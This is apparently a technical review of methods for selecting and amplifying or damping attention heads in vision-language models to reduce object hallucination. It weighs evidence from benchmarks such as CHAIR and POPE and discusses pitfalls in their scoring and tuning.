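The method classifies heads by this share and by depth. "Perception heads" are in early layers and have an image share above a threshold, while "reasoning heads" are in later layers and have a share below a second, much lower threshold. In Ocean-R1, a multimodal reasoning model, perception heads are in layers up to 7 and put at least 22% of their attention on the image. Reasoning heads are in layer 3 or later and put at most 1% there. The method amplifies both groups.

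The depth condition reflects the idea that early layers gather visual evidence and later layers reason over text, but the best boundaries depended on the task. Lu and colleagues tested more than 150 combinations and found a gap of 27.4% between the best and worst settings. On SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, results were best with a perception boundary around layers 5 to 9 and a reasoning boundary around layers 2 to 5. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, they were best when the reasoning heads started near layer 10. Lu and colleagues chose their final boundaries using three of the benchmarks on which they also report accuracy, so the method probably looks somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

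A head with a high image share isn't necessarily worth amplifying. When Lu and colleagues amplified only the perception heads, accuracy on MMStar, another multimodal benchmark, rose by 6.7 points in Kimi-VL but fell by 1.5 points in Ocean-R1. One reason may be attention sinks among the image tokens. The share also doesn't measure how much the value vectors at those tokens add to the head's output.

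A fixed threshold on image share also becomes harder to meet as the text grows. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens has an image share of 90%. After the model has written another 512 tokens, the same even spread gives a share of 50%, so the head looks much less visual even though its behavior hasn't changed.

In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) questioned whether low attention to the image reliably indicates hallucination. They divided each head's attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own answer, and compared correct words with hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The relationship between image attention and hallucination reversed between yes/no questions and captions. Even within one task, heads often showed opposite relationships.

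Wang and colleagues grouped the hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5's captions by their attention patterns and found three clusters. One had reduced attention to the image, as the usual explanation predicts. Another had unusually high attention to the model's own text, and the third to the image. Selecting heads by the share of their attention that goes to the image would treat that third pattern as good grounding.

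Individual heads were much more consistent. Each had a typical way of dividing its attention when the model produced correct words, which Wang and colleagues call its faithful role. Estimates of this role from two halves of the data correlated at 0.9999 or higher. Role-Break is a head's departure from its faithful role, measured in standard deviations. If a head normally puts 40% of its attention on the image, with a standard deviation of 5 points, then a share of 55% has a Role-Break of +3.

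A linear classifier built on these departures reached an average AUROC of 93% across six models and four benchmarks, meaning it scored a random hallucinated word above a random correct one about 93% of the time. Averaging the heads within each layer lost information, so the signal depends on which heads depart from their roles. The classifier needs words labelled as correct or hallucinated, but a few hundred labels were enough for most of its performance. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the heads, and they note that the departures could cause the errors, result from them, or reflect an attempt at correction inside the model. For now, Role-Break is better suited to flagging doubtful words than to choosing heads to amplify.

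### The word a head favours

Ortu and colleagues looked at what heads write instead of where they attend. Their prompts pair an unusual image with a sentence whose expected ending contradicts it. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the text reads "The wolf is howling at the". The model continues with "moon" without the image but tends towards "sun" when the image is included.

For each head, they computed the direct contribution to the word scores at the last position, as Yu and colleagues did in Pythia. With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, this is

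$$A_hW_h^OW_U.$$

They then counted how often each head scored the expected word above the visible one, over 436 examples in LLaVA-NeXT and 432 in Gemma3. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the visible word scored the expected word higher in only 15% of examples on average, compared with 85% for the 20 heads that most favoured the expected word. Both groups were mostly in the final layers. Ortu and colleagues chose 20 heads because changing more had no further effect and risked destabilising the model.

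This rule does not use attention, so attention can serve as an independent check. The image-favouring heads put 52% of their attention on the image in Gemma3 and 61% in LLaVA-NeXT, compared with an average of 22% in both models. They also attended to the right part of the image. On 20 images with the unexpected object outlined, these heads gave patches inside the outline about 4.4 times as much attention as background patches in Gemma3, and about twice as much in LLaVA-NeXT. The ratio for random heads was close to 1.

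Logit inspection measures only a head's direct effect on the next word. A head that finds the sun in the image and passes that information to a later head may favour neither word itself, so the method would miss it. The conversion is also approximate, because later layers would normally transform the head's output before the model picks a word.

The rule may also miss the heads that matter for ordinary images, because it selects heads that handle conflicts between image and expectation. Ortu and colleagues set the image attention of their 20 heads to zero at the last position and ran the models on POPE questions. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma3, but fell to 50% when they removed the image. They conclude that the models use these heads specifically to resolve conflicts. Alternatively, the heads may help with ordinary questions, but other heads or earlier positions supply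 the same information when these heads are switched off.

The selection mostly carries over between sets of conflicts. Ortu and colleagues repeated it on Visual CounterFact, which contains recoloured objects such as a blue strawberry. Of the 20 image-favouring heads selected in each model, 13 matched the original selection in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 did in Gemma3. Two random sets of 20 from LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, or about 1.6 if both sets came from the last eight layers. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but it doesn't show that the same heads would help with an ordinary caption.

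### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching directly tests whether the answer depends on a head, while the rules so far rely only on observing heads. A researcher runs the model on two slightly different inputs, copies a head's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did this with the recoloured objects. They showed a model the blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept only examples in which the model answered both questions correctly, here "blue" and "red". They then copied each head's output at the last position from the run with one question to the run with the other, in both directions.

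Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The source is the run that the output comes from, and the target is the run that receives it. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is −4 when the question is about this strawberry and +4 when it is about strawberries in general. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second lowers $\Delta$ from 4 to 2, the head's restoration score is $(2-4)/(-4-4) = 0.25$, meaning that $\Delta$ moved a quarter of the way to its value in the first run.

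Each head gets one score for each direction. Lietzow and colleagues found the axis along which these pairs of scores varied most and selected the heads more than two standard deviations out along it. Across five models from three families, this selected 2.5% to 4.8% of heads. Most were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards that of the source run in both directions.

These turned out to be the wrong heads to amplify for more visual grounding. When Lietzow and colleagues set the promoting heads' outputs to zero, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture, while only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. The models mainly needed these heads to answer from memory when the image showed something else. Amplifying them because of their large causal effect could easily make the models rely less on the image.

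Which heads are selected depends on which two runs are compared. In the first test, the image stayed the same and the question changed, so patching found heads that respond to the question. Lietzow and colleagues also tried a comparison that fits grounding better, keeping the question the same and replacing the recoloured photograph with the original. This selected 1.6% to 5.8% of heads, 61% of which had also appeared in the first test. Removing the promoting heads in this second set changed 40.6% of the answers about the picture in Qwen-VL 3B and 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B, where the colour must have other ways of reaching the answer.

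Patching also finds heads that rules needing less compute would miss. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads from the first test put 19 to 24 percentage points more attention on the image when the question was about it. In PaliGemma, the selected heads mattered just as much, but their image attention barely changed between the two questions, while the content of the tokens they attended to did change.

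Logit inspection would have missed many heads too. In every model, a small group of late heads had the picture's colour among their 20 most strongly promoted words in more than 80% of examples. For most of the other selected heads, this almost never happened. Lietzow and colleagues call the late heads writing heads. They call the earlier ones routing heads because these affect what information reaches the answer without promoting the colour word themselves.

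Removing heads one at a time can hide their importance. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 promoting heads changed many answers, and 85.5% of those changes could not be produced by removing any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, however, one head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect.

The selected heads were fairly stable. When Lietzow and colleagues left out a fifth of the examples, they recovered exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs. They also repeated the search on images with other kinds of conflict, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found 83% to 100% of the original promoting heads again. This second dataset had only 17 to 33 usable examples per model, but the result at least shows that the heads are not specific to colours.

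### Heads that follow a region

Kang, Kim and some of the colleagues they studied visual sinks with have also looked for heads that locate objects (*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, 2025). They gave models an image and a phrase describing one object in it. They kept heads that put enough attention on the image, at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and then checked whether that attention was concentrated in one place.

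To do this, they marked every patch with above-average attention and grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters. If $P(C_i)$ is the share of marked patches in cluster $i$, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i).$$

The entropy is 0 if all marked patches form one cluster, about 0.69 if they form two equal clusters, and about 2.30 if they are ten isolated patches. For each of 1,000 image-phrase pairs, Kang and colleagues recorded the ten heads with the lowest entropy. The heads recorded most often are the "localization heads".

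The ranking used no information about where the objects were, but it agreed well with their true outlines (rank correlations above 0.7). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the combined attention maps of only three heads located the described object 86.5% of the time on the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test for this task. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to produce object locations, reached 87.0%.

A head that always attends to one sink patch would also meet these two criteria, since it has high image attention and a single cluster. The agreement with object outlines suggests that few of the top heads do this. But a head can attend accurately to an object without having much influence on the answer.

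Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, searched for heads whose attention moves when the model has to describe a different region. They used comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. If $A_{k,k}$ is a head's attention on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, its gaze score is

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}.$$

A head that always puts half its attention on the relevant panel scores 0.5, while a head with the same image share that always puts half its attention on the first panel scores about 0.08.

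Gandikota and Bau took the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B as gaze heads. Most were in layers 20 to 28. When they forced these heads to put all their image attention on one panel, the model's answer described that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. They did the same with localization heads and with "image heads", which have unusually high image attention for their layer. Both sets redirected the answer more often than chance but less often than the gaze heads did. Only 13 heads appeared in the top 100 of all three rankings, so the three labels don't describe a single group of heads.

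The gaze heads also worked on ordinary photographs, and the same search found similar heads in several other model families. Redirection was less successful in the LLaVA models, which most studies of head amplification use. It succeeded in 39.0% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Gandikota and Bau suspect this is because LLaVA's developers kept the vision encoder fixed during training, but they have not tested this in a controlled comparison.

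A follow-up from November 2026 traced where the gaze heads get their direction. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter is inside the star. Patching showed several steps:

1. At the word "star", 16 "binding heads" match the shape to a panel.
2. Another 16 "relay heads" carry the panel's location to the position where the model writes its answer.
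3. There, 32 gaze heads use the location to read the letter from the image.

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model must also choose which one to report next. Gandikota and colleagues found no small set of heads that makes this choice. The computation is spread over layers 20 to 25, and the gaze heads read out the result.

Amplifying gaze heads would strengthen the content they read from the chosen region, but these heads don't choose the region. If the model has already selected the wrong part of the image, amplifying the heads more will mostly strengthen the wrong content, at least for the current word.

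The study also compared 32 gaze heads selected by patching with the 100 heads that had the highest attention-based gaze scores. Of the 32, 23 were also among the 100. Patching the queries of the 32 heads had a larger effect, moving the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100. However, the task was narrow, and searches on tasks about shapes or drawn objects found partly different heads.

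A result from Gandikota and colleagues bears on Ortu and colleagues' POPE experiment. When the gaze heads' attention to the image was blocked, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because information about the letter had also passed from the image to the tokens between the question's shape word and the answer. With both routes blocked, only 2.6% of the answers were still right. An unchanged score after switching off some heads at the last position is therefore weak evidence that those heads do nothing.

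### What each rule requires

The rules differ in how much preparation they need and in how well their selections carry over to new inputs:

| Rule | Labels or prepared data | Cost | Selection | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removal (He and colleagues) | None | One extra run per answer | New for each image | One sample's heads work poorly on other images |
| Image share and depth (Lu and colleagues) | None for scoring, benchmark answers for tuning | Almost none | Varies with the input | Best layer boundaries differ by task |
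| Logit inspection (Ortu and colleagues) | An expected and a visible word per image | One run per example | Fixed | 13 or 14 of 20 heads shared by two conflict datasets |
| Activation patching (Lietzow and colleagues) | Paired prompts with competing answers | One test per head, example and direction | Fixed | 83% to 100% of promoting heads found again |
| Localization heads (Kang and colleagues) | Images with descriptive phrases | 1,000 runs | Fixed | Same criteria work in ten models |
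| Gaze score (Gandikota and Bau) | Images with known regions | 3,000 runs | Fixed | From comics to photographs, but weak in LLaVA |

Activation patching takes by far the most compute. Lietzow and colleagues tested each of LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads on 80 examples in two directions, which makes about 164,000 tests. But each test has to recompute only the last position, and the search has to be done only once per model. Per-image selection takes little enough compute to run with every answer, but VHD has the weaknesses described above. One compromise would be to find a pool of candidate heads by patching and then use a quick score to choose among them for each image.

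Whatever rule researchers use to select heads, they should use separate data to choose the heads, decide how many to use, and measure the result. Otherwise some of the reported benefit may come from fitting the selection to the test data. Gandikota and colleagues ranked the heads on 200 pairs of inputs, chose the number of heads on 100 others, and reported results on 500 more.

### Random heads from the same layers

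Amplifying almost any group of heads can change the model's output, including the length of its captions, which affects CHAIR scores. An improvement after amplifying selected heads therefore doesn't prove that the choice of heads caused it.

Ortu and colleagues found that attention modules in LLaVA-NeXT tended to favour what the image showed, especially in the last four layers, while feed-forward networks tended to favour the expected answer. Doubling a random half of the heads in late layers might therefore make the model rely more on the image simply by giving attention more weight relative to the feed-forward networks.

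The right comparison is to amplify the same number of random heads in the same layers with the same gain. Random heads from the whole model are a poorer control because depth itself has a large effect. In Song and Yoo's experiments, the same attention change that worked in middle and late layers nearly destroyed accuracy in very early ones. If the selected heads are in late layers and the random ones are everywhere, a difference between them could come from the layers alone. It would be better still to match the size of the heads' outputs, since the same gain has more effect on a head with a larger output. The test should also be repeated with several random sets.

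Changing randomly chosen heads can have a considerable effect. When Gandikota and Bau redirected attention to large objects in photographs, the model named the intended object in 80.3% of cases with gaze heads and in 36.6% with other heads. Judging the gaze heads by the 80.3% alone would therefore overstate their contribution.

The published controls vary in strength. Ortu and colleagues applied their intervention to 100 random heads and saw no substantial change, but they do not say that these heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. If they drew them evenly from LLaVA-NeXT's 32 layers, about 25 would be in the last eight, so the test still has some value. Gandikota and colleagues always drew their random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Patching the queries of 32 such heads never moved the answer to the intended panel, while patching those of the gaze heads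 did so 74.0% of the time.

The main paper reports no test of VHR with random heads. The closest experiment applied one sample's heads to other images, with the same layers and gain. On LLaVA-1.5, these heads lowered CHAIR-S by about 5 points, while heads selected for each image lowered it by about 16. This suggests that the choice of heads accounts for much of the improvement. But the reused heads were sensitive to at least one image, so they were not chosen at random, and on LLaVA-NeXT they made the results worse. Doubling a random half of the heads in each of VHR's layers would be a simple test of how much the VHD score adds.

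## Does amplification reduce invented objects and wrong answers?

The clearest evidence that amplification reduces object hallucination comes from the tests of VHR. He and colleagues asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to describe 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. They repeated the test on five random samples of 500 images and averaged the results. In each pair of figures below, the first comes from greedy decoding without amplification and the second from VHR:

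| Model | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 45.32 → 37.76 | 12.98 → 9.75 | 91 → 106 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.68 → 33.32 | 14.32 → 9.71 | 83 → 81 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.08 → 24.96 | 8.08 → 6.80 | 157 → 157 |

On LLaVA-1.5, VHR reduced the number of captions with an invented object from about 248 in 500 to about 167. LLaVA-NeXT made fewer errors to begin with, and VHR lowered its CHAIR-S by 14%, compared with 33% on LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-NeXT's drop of 4 points is about twice the standard deviation between samples, so it is probably real, but a single sample of 500 images might not have been enough to establish it.

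Shorter captions can't explain these results, because InstructBLIP's captions became longer and the others barely changed in length. But He and colleagues do not report how many of the real objects the captions mention. Word count is a poor substitute, because a model could name fewer objects, both real and invented, and write more about colours or the mood of the scene instead.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this did not happen. He et al. had GPT-4o compare answers with and without VHR on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 varied images. On a ten-point scale, its ratings for detail changed by at most 0.12, while those for accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.4. The test is small, and they instructed GPT-4o to pay extra attention to hallucination.

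Much of the benefit on LLaVA-1.5 came from a single early layer. Amplifying heads only in the second layer lowered CHAIR-S to 40.80%, while amplifying them only in the last 14 layers lowered it to 41.96%. Doing both lowered it to 33.32%, a reduction almost exactly equal to the sum of the other two. He et al. suggest that the early and late layers reduce hallucination through different mechanisms. They also warn that amplifying the second layer doesn't help everywhere and can make results less stable on harder benchmarks.

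The results of these layer experiments match the main results to two decimal places, so He and colleagues apparently chose the layers using the test images. This is unlikely to explain a drop of 16 points, but it makes the exact size of the drop less reliable. LLaVA-NeXT uses the same layers and gain as LLaVA-1.5, so its smaller improvement may better indicate how much the method helps a model it wasn't tuned for.

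### Why yes/no answers barely change

VHR's effect on POPE is much smaller. The average F1 rises from 84.98 to 85.47 on LLaVA-1.5, from 85.36 to 85.52 on InstructBLIP and from 88.51 to 88.87 on LLaVA-NeXT. Correcting around 40 of the 9,000 answers would raise F1 by half a point, and POPE's labels contain more errors than that.

He et al. attribute the small effect to the yes/no format. A one-word answer is too short for the model to drift towards the language prior, as it does in long captions.

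The scoring also makes the caption result look larger. CHAIR-S counts a caption as wrong if any of its objects is invented. If a caption mentions five objects and each has a 14% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the caption has a 53% chance of containing an error. Lowering the chance per object to 10% lowers the chance per caption to 41%, so a 4-point improvement per object becomes a 12-point improvement per caption. CHAIR-I is the fairer comparison with POPE because it scores each object, and on LLaVA-1.5 it fell by 4.6 points.

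Most of LLaVA-1.5's mistakes on POPE are also missed objects, not hallucinations. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran a compressed 4-bit version of the model on all 9,000 questions, and it made 1,281 errors. Of these, 944 were "no" answers about objects that were in the image, and only 337 were false "yes" answers. If amplification removed a third of the false "yes" answers, roughly matching its effect on CHAIR-I, and changed nothing else, the average F1 would rise by only about 1.1 points.

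More attention to the image might not help with the hardest questions. On the adversarial questions, Jayakumar and Thilak found that the last text token's attention to the image in layers 14 to 20 was 8.0% for wrong answers and 7.4% for correct ones. They suggest that the model attends more to the image when uncertain. But their measure averages over all heads, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from amplifying a few well-chosen ones.

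### Which tokens count as "yes"?

Jayakumar and Thilak's main finding is that a POPE score can change by several points even when the model's answers stay the same. Some evaluation code compares the model's scores for a "yes" token and a "no" token and takes the higher one as the answer, instead of reading the generated text. But LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has four single-token versions of each word, with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space.

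In all 9,000 questions, the model used the capitalised versions with a leading space. One method of reading the answer compares only the lower-case versions without a space, which the model never generated. On the adversarial questions, this method misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak compared it with a method that takes the highest score among all eight versions:

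| POPE questions | F1 from two tokens | F1 from eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 76.08 | 82.21 |
| Popular | 79.61 | 84.98 |
| Random | 83.97 | 87.13 |

Scoring answers from the output text can also fail. With InstructBLIP, searching the output for the first "yes" or "no" gave an F1 of 66.67 on all three sets, the score of a model that always answers "yes". Using the right tokens gave 81.83 to 88.15. Reusing LLaVA-1.5's eight token IDs on Qwen2-VL gave an F1 of zero, because those IDs stand for different tokens in Qwen2-VL's vocabulary.

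Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that test ways of reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, none of which states how the answers were read. The papers' adversarial baselines for this model range from 73.54 to 82.07, and five of the six report gains smaller than the 6.13-point difference between the two reading methods. The exception is VisFlow, an attention-editing method from *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025), which gained 10.81 points, starting from the lowest baseline of the six.

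These gains may still be real. Differences in numerical precision, prompts or decoding could also explain why the baselines vary, and a comparison within one paper can be fair if both runs use the same sound method. With the two-token method, however, an intervention could raise F1 by changing the scores of the two unused tokens, without changing any answers.

The survey did not include VHR, but VHR's baselines look sound. He and colleagues report an average of 84.98 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, which is close to the average of Jayakumar and Thilak's eight-token results (84.8) and well above their two-token average (79.9). He and colleagues' InstructBLIP baseline is also consistent with reading the correct token. This evidence is only suggestive, because Jayakumar and Thilak caution against inferring the method from a score. If the baselines are sound, VHR's gains on POPE are probably real but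 very small.

### Reasoning models

Lu and colleagues tested amplification on a wider range of questions, using three models trained to reason at length before they answer. They used five benchmarks, which cover mathematics with figures, visual illusions and misleading images, and general image understanding. Average accuracy over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark rose by 4.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 6.8 points, for Ocean-R1 on SEED-Bench, and the smallest was 0.2, for R1-Onevision on the mathematics benchmark MathVista.

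This looks stronger than VHR's result on POPE, but it is weaker evidence for visual grounding because Lu and colleagues also amplified heads that attend mostly to text. They tested each group separately. Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Image-oriented heads only | Text-oriented heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | +3.6 | +4.0 | +4.8 |
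| Ocean-R1 | +0.9 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| R1-Onevision | +1.3 | −1.2 | +2.2 |
| Average | +1.9 | +2.3 | +4.2 |

Amplifying only the image-oriented heads gave less than half the total gain, and almost none of it in Ocean-R1. This is plausible because many of these models' errors don't come from misreading the image. Lu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations and attributed about 16% to perception, 20% to faulty reasoning and 10% to both.

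In one example, the image shows a version of the "tear down this wall" speech addressed to Brezhnev instead of Gorbachev. The unmodified model read the name Brezhnev correctly but concluded that the speech was addressed to Gorbachev. With amplification, it answered correctly. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger reasoning heads in layers 10 to 23.

The 27.4% gap between the best and worst layer boundaries is several times the method's average benefit, so applying amplification to a new model without tuning the settings may not help, or may make the model worse. The gain of 1.14 that Lu and colleagues preferred among 24 scaling strategies is not a firm guide, because their final settings use gains of 1.16 to 1.20 for image-oriented heads and 1.30 to 1.40 for text-oriented heads.

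Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the gains, like the layer boundaries, using the test benchmarks, so part of the reported benefit may be luck. If 150 settings were equally good and their measured scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best setting would look about 2.6 points better than average by luck alone. The effect of luck should be smaller here because neighbouring settings amplify many of the same heads, but it could still account for a noticeable part of a 4.2-point improvement.

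A comparison of two of the models suggests the same thing. Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision both derive from Qwen2.5-VL and use the same layer boundaries, which Lu and colleagues chose from experiments on Ocean-R1. Ocean-R1 gained 5.4 points, while R1-Onevision gained 2.2. The two models may respond differently to amplification, but overfitting to Ocean-R1 would also produce this gap.

*Intervene-All-Paths* (2025), which scales some heads up and others down, avoids some of this problem by selecting its heads using images and questions entirely different from those in the test.

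### Damping the heads that ignore the image

Lu and colleagues argue that amplifying useful heads is safer than damping others. Let $u_h$ be the usefulness of head $h$, meaning how far its output points in the direction that favours the right answer. If one ignores normalisation, the total change from a set of gains is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \sum_h (g_h - 1)\,u_h.$$

A gain above 1 helps if $u_h$ is positive, and a gain below 1 helps if $u_h$ is negative. Lu and colleagues assume that heads outside the selected groups are harmless or mildly useful on average, so damping them would lose some benefit.

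Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, tested the opposite assumption. Their method, SPIN, ranks the heads in each layer by their attention scores for the image tokens and multiplies the outputs of the lowest-ranked heads by a number close to zero. Unlike VHR, it makes a new selection for every word. Sarkar and colleagues also report an F1 score for captions, which combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that the caption mentions:

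| Model | Share of heads damped in treated layers | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | Caption F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | 44.4 → 26.4 | 12.3 → 7.6 | 77.8 → 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10% | 41.4 → 29.2 | 10.9 → 7.9 | 78.9 → 79.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 30% | 46.2 → 29.6 | 11.7 → 8.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 |
| Shikra | 40% | 55.2 → 30.6 | 14.0 → 8.0 | 75.4 → 75.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 31.4 → 17.6 | 11.1 → 8.4 | 70.6 → 68.4 |
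| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 20% | 35.6 → 26.8 | 8.6 → 7.4 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 34.8 → 30.6 | 7.9 → 7.5 | 75.7 → 74.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SPIN changed only one or two of the 32 heads in each layer and lowered CHAIR-S by 41%, compared with 33% for VHR. This doesn't establish that damping works better than amplification, because the two studies used different prompts and images, and their baselines for this model differ by 5 points. But the result suggests that some heads harm captioning, contrary to Lu and colleagues' assumption.

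F1 can stay stable even when captions miss more objects. If one takes precision to be 100% minus CHAIR-I, the figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B imply that its captions mentioned about 70% of the real objects before damping and 67% afterwards. A stronger setting lowered CHAIR-S to 16.6%, but the implied share of real objects fell to 62%. With SPIN, GPT-4o's ratings rose from 6.50 to 7.19 out of ten for accuracy but fell from 6.83 to 6.12 for detail. Part of SPIN's improvement therefore comes from mentioning less.

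Caption length also complicates the MiniGPT-4 results. In one setting, SPIN lowered CHAIR-S from 31.4% to 19.6%, but the average caption grew from 84 words to 321 because the model repeated itself. Repeating a correct sentence adds no invented objects, so it does not raise CHAIR-S. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the repetition by making recently used words less likely, which shortened the captions to about 45 words in the setting that produced the 17.6% in the table. The unmodified model's captions were almost twice as long, and Sarkar and colleagues do not report its score with the same repetition penalty. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from shorter captions.

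The opposite problem can occur with VHR. A gain of 4 lowered CHAIR-S to 3.64% even though the captions grew to 145 words. He et al. treat this as a sign that the model's behaviour has broken down.

Early layers again seem to have a disproportionate effect on object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, whether the intervention strengthens some heads or weakens others. When Sarkar and colleagues switched off 5% of heads in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 44.4% to 17.4%. When they left the first three layers alone, it fell only to 42.0%. VHR also got about half its benefit on the same model from the second layer.

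It is less clear that SPIN works because it finds heads that ignore the image. When Sarkar and colleagues ranked heads by their attention to all tokens, including text, CHAIR-S was 17.6%, which differs by one caption in 500 from the result of ranking by attention to image tokens alone. This may be because most of the tokens in the prompt are image tokens, so the two rankings are similar. The choice of heads did matter, since ranking by the size of the query vectors gave a much worse CHAIR-S of 40.4% with 10% of heads switched off.

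SPIN's results also depend on tuning. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, switching off 10% of heads in every layer lowered CHAIR-S from 41.4% to 29.6%. Switching off 5% raised it to 45.8%, and switching off 15% left it almost unchanged at 41.6%. A real effect would not normally appear at one value and vanish on both sides of it. Sarkar and colleagues chose the share of heads, the layers and the strength by comparing CHAIR and F1 scores, and they do not mention using separate images for tuning.

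SPIN has a larger effect on POPE than VHR does, but Sarkar and colleagues used a harder version in which earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation. With SPIN, F1 on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 84.3 to 87.5. This fits the idea that interventions help more when a lot of text can draw the model's attention away from the image. Sarkar and colleagues also damped a larger share of heads for POPE than for captions, so tuning SPIN separately for POPE may explain some of the difference.

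The improvement in POPE F1 nearly disappeared (81.7 to 81.8) under nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most probable ones. SPIN still reduced invented objects in sampled captions on some models, but less reliably. Many chat systems sample their words, so results from greedy decoding may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, use a different method called head-wise perturbation. They multiply the heads' attention by random noise and add a loss that focuses on words sensitive to the image, to get more heads to use visual information and make the model less dependent on a few dominant ones. They report consistent gains across model designs and sizes. But a loss function implies training, so these gains are not evidence that scaling heads at inference time works.

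### Results on newer models

Most of the evidence comes from old models. VHR's tests cover InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, all released by early 2024. The newest model in SPIN's tests, Qwen2.5-VL, is from 2025, as are Lu and colleagues' three reasoning models. None of these models has more than 16 billion parameters.

*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) tests its method, HAVAE, on Qwen2-VL. HAVAE strengthens 300 selected heads and lowers CHAIR-S from 27.6% to 22.8% and CHAIR-I from 8.8% to 6.2%. The POPE score rises by only 0.2 points, from 89.1 to 89.3, so the larger improvement on captions than on yes/no answers is not specific to VHR or LLaVA. The two tasks also used different strengths. HAVAE's default is 0.1, but captions and long conversations on Qwen2-VL use 0.6.

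No published study appears to have tested head-output amplification on Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5, two newer families of open models. The closest studies use different operations. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) increases attention to relevant parts of the image within selected heads, and its models include Qwen3-VL-30B. *Self-Correction Inside the Model* (2026) reports better results on Qwen3-VL-8B, but its method uses attention between layers and does not scale heads. These studies suggest that changing the internal activations of newer models can still help, but they don't show whether doubling the outputs of image-sensitive heads would.

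Existing results give some reason to expect smaller benefits on newer models. VHR lowered CHAIR-S by 16 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 4 on LLaVA-NeXT, and SPIN lowered it by 18 and 9 points on the same two models. HAVAE lowered it by 5 points on Qwen2-VL. SPIN lowered it by 4 points on Qwen2.5-VL but also lowered F1. The newer models invent fewer objects to begin with, but the reductions are smaller in proportion too.

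## Can amplification make a model believe an image that contradicts its expectations?

Most object hallucinations add a plausible but absent object to an otherwise accurate description. An image that contradicts the language prior is a stricter test of visual grounding. For example, when the image shows a wolf howling at the sun, the text makes "moon" a likely answer. Researchers count the answer that matches the image as correct, although an unusual image can itself be false. If head amplification strengthens visual grounding, it should make "sun" more likely.

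### The wolf and the sun

The wolf comes from WHOOPS-AHA, a dataset that Ortu and colleagues built from 500 deliberately implausible images. For each image, GPT-4o wrote a sentence with a natural but wrong ending. It also listed endings that fit common knowledge ("moon", "night") and endings that fit the image ("sun", "daylight", "morning"). Two other language models rated how well the endings fit, giving averages of 4.43 out of 5 for common knowledge and 4.69 for the image.

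Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma3 gives it about 100%. With the image, "sun" becomes the more likely ending, at 26% for LLaVA-NeXT and 44% for Gemma3, while "moon" drops to 17% and 0.02%. Across the dataset, the expected ending is still more likely than the one shown in the image in 27% of examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3. Both models therefore already follow the image in about three quarters of examples, and amplification can only help with the rest.

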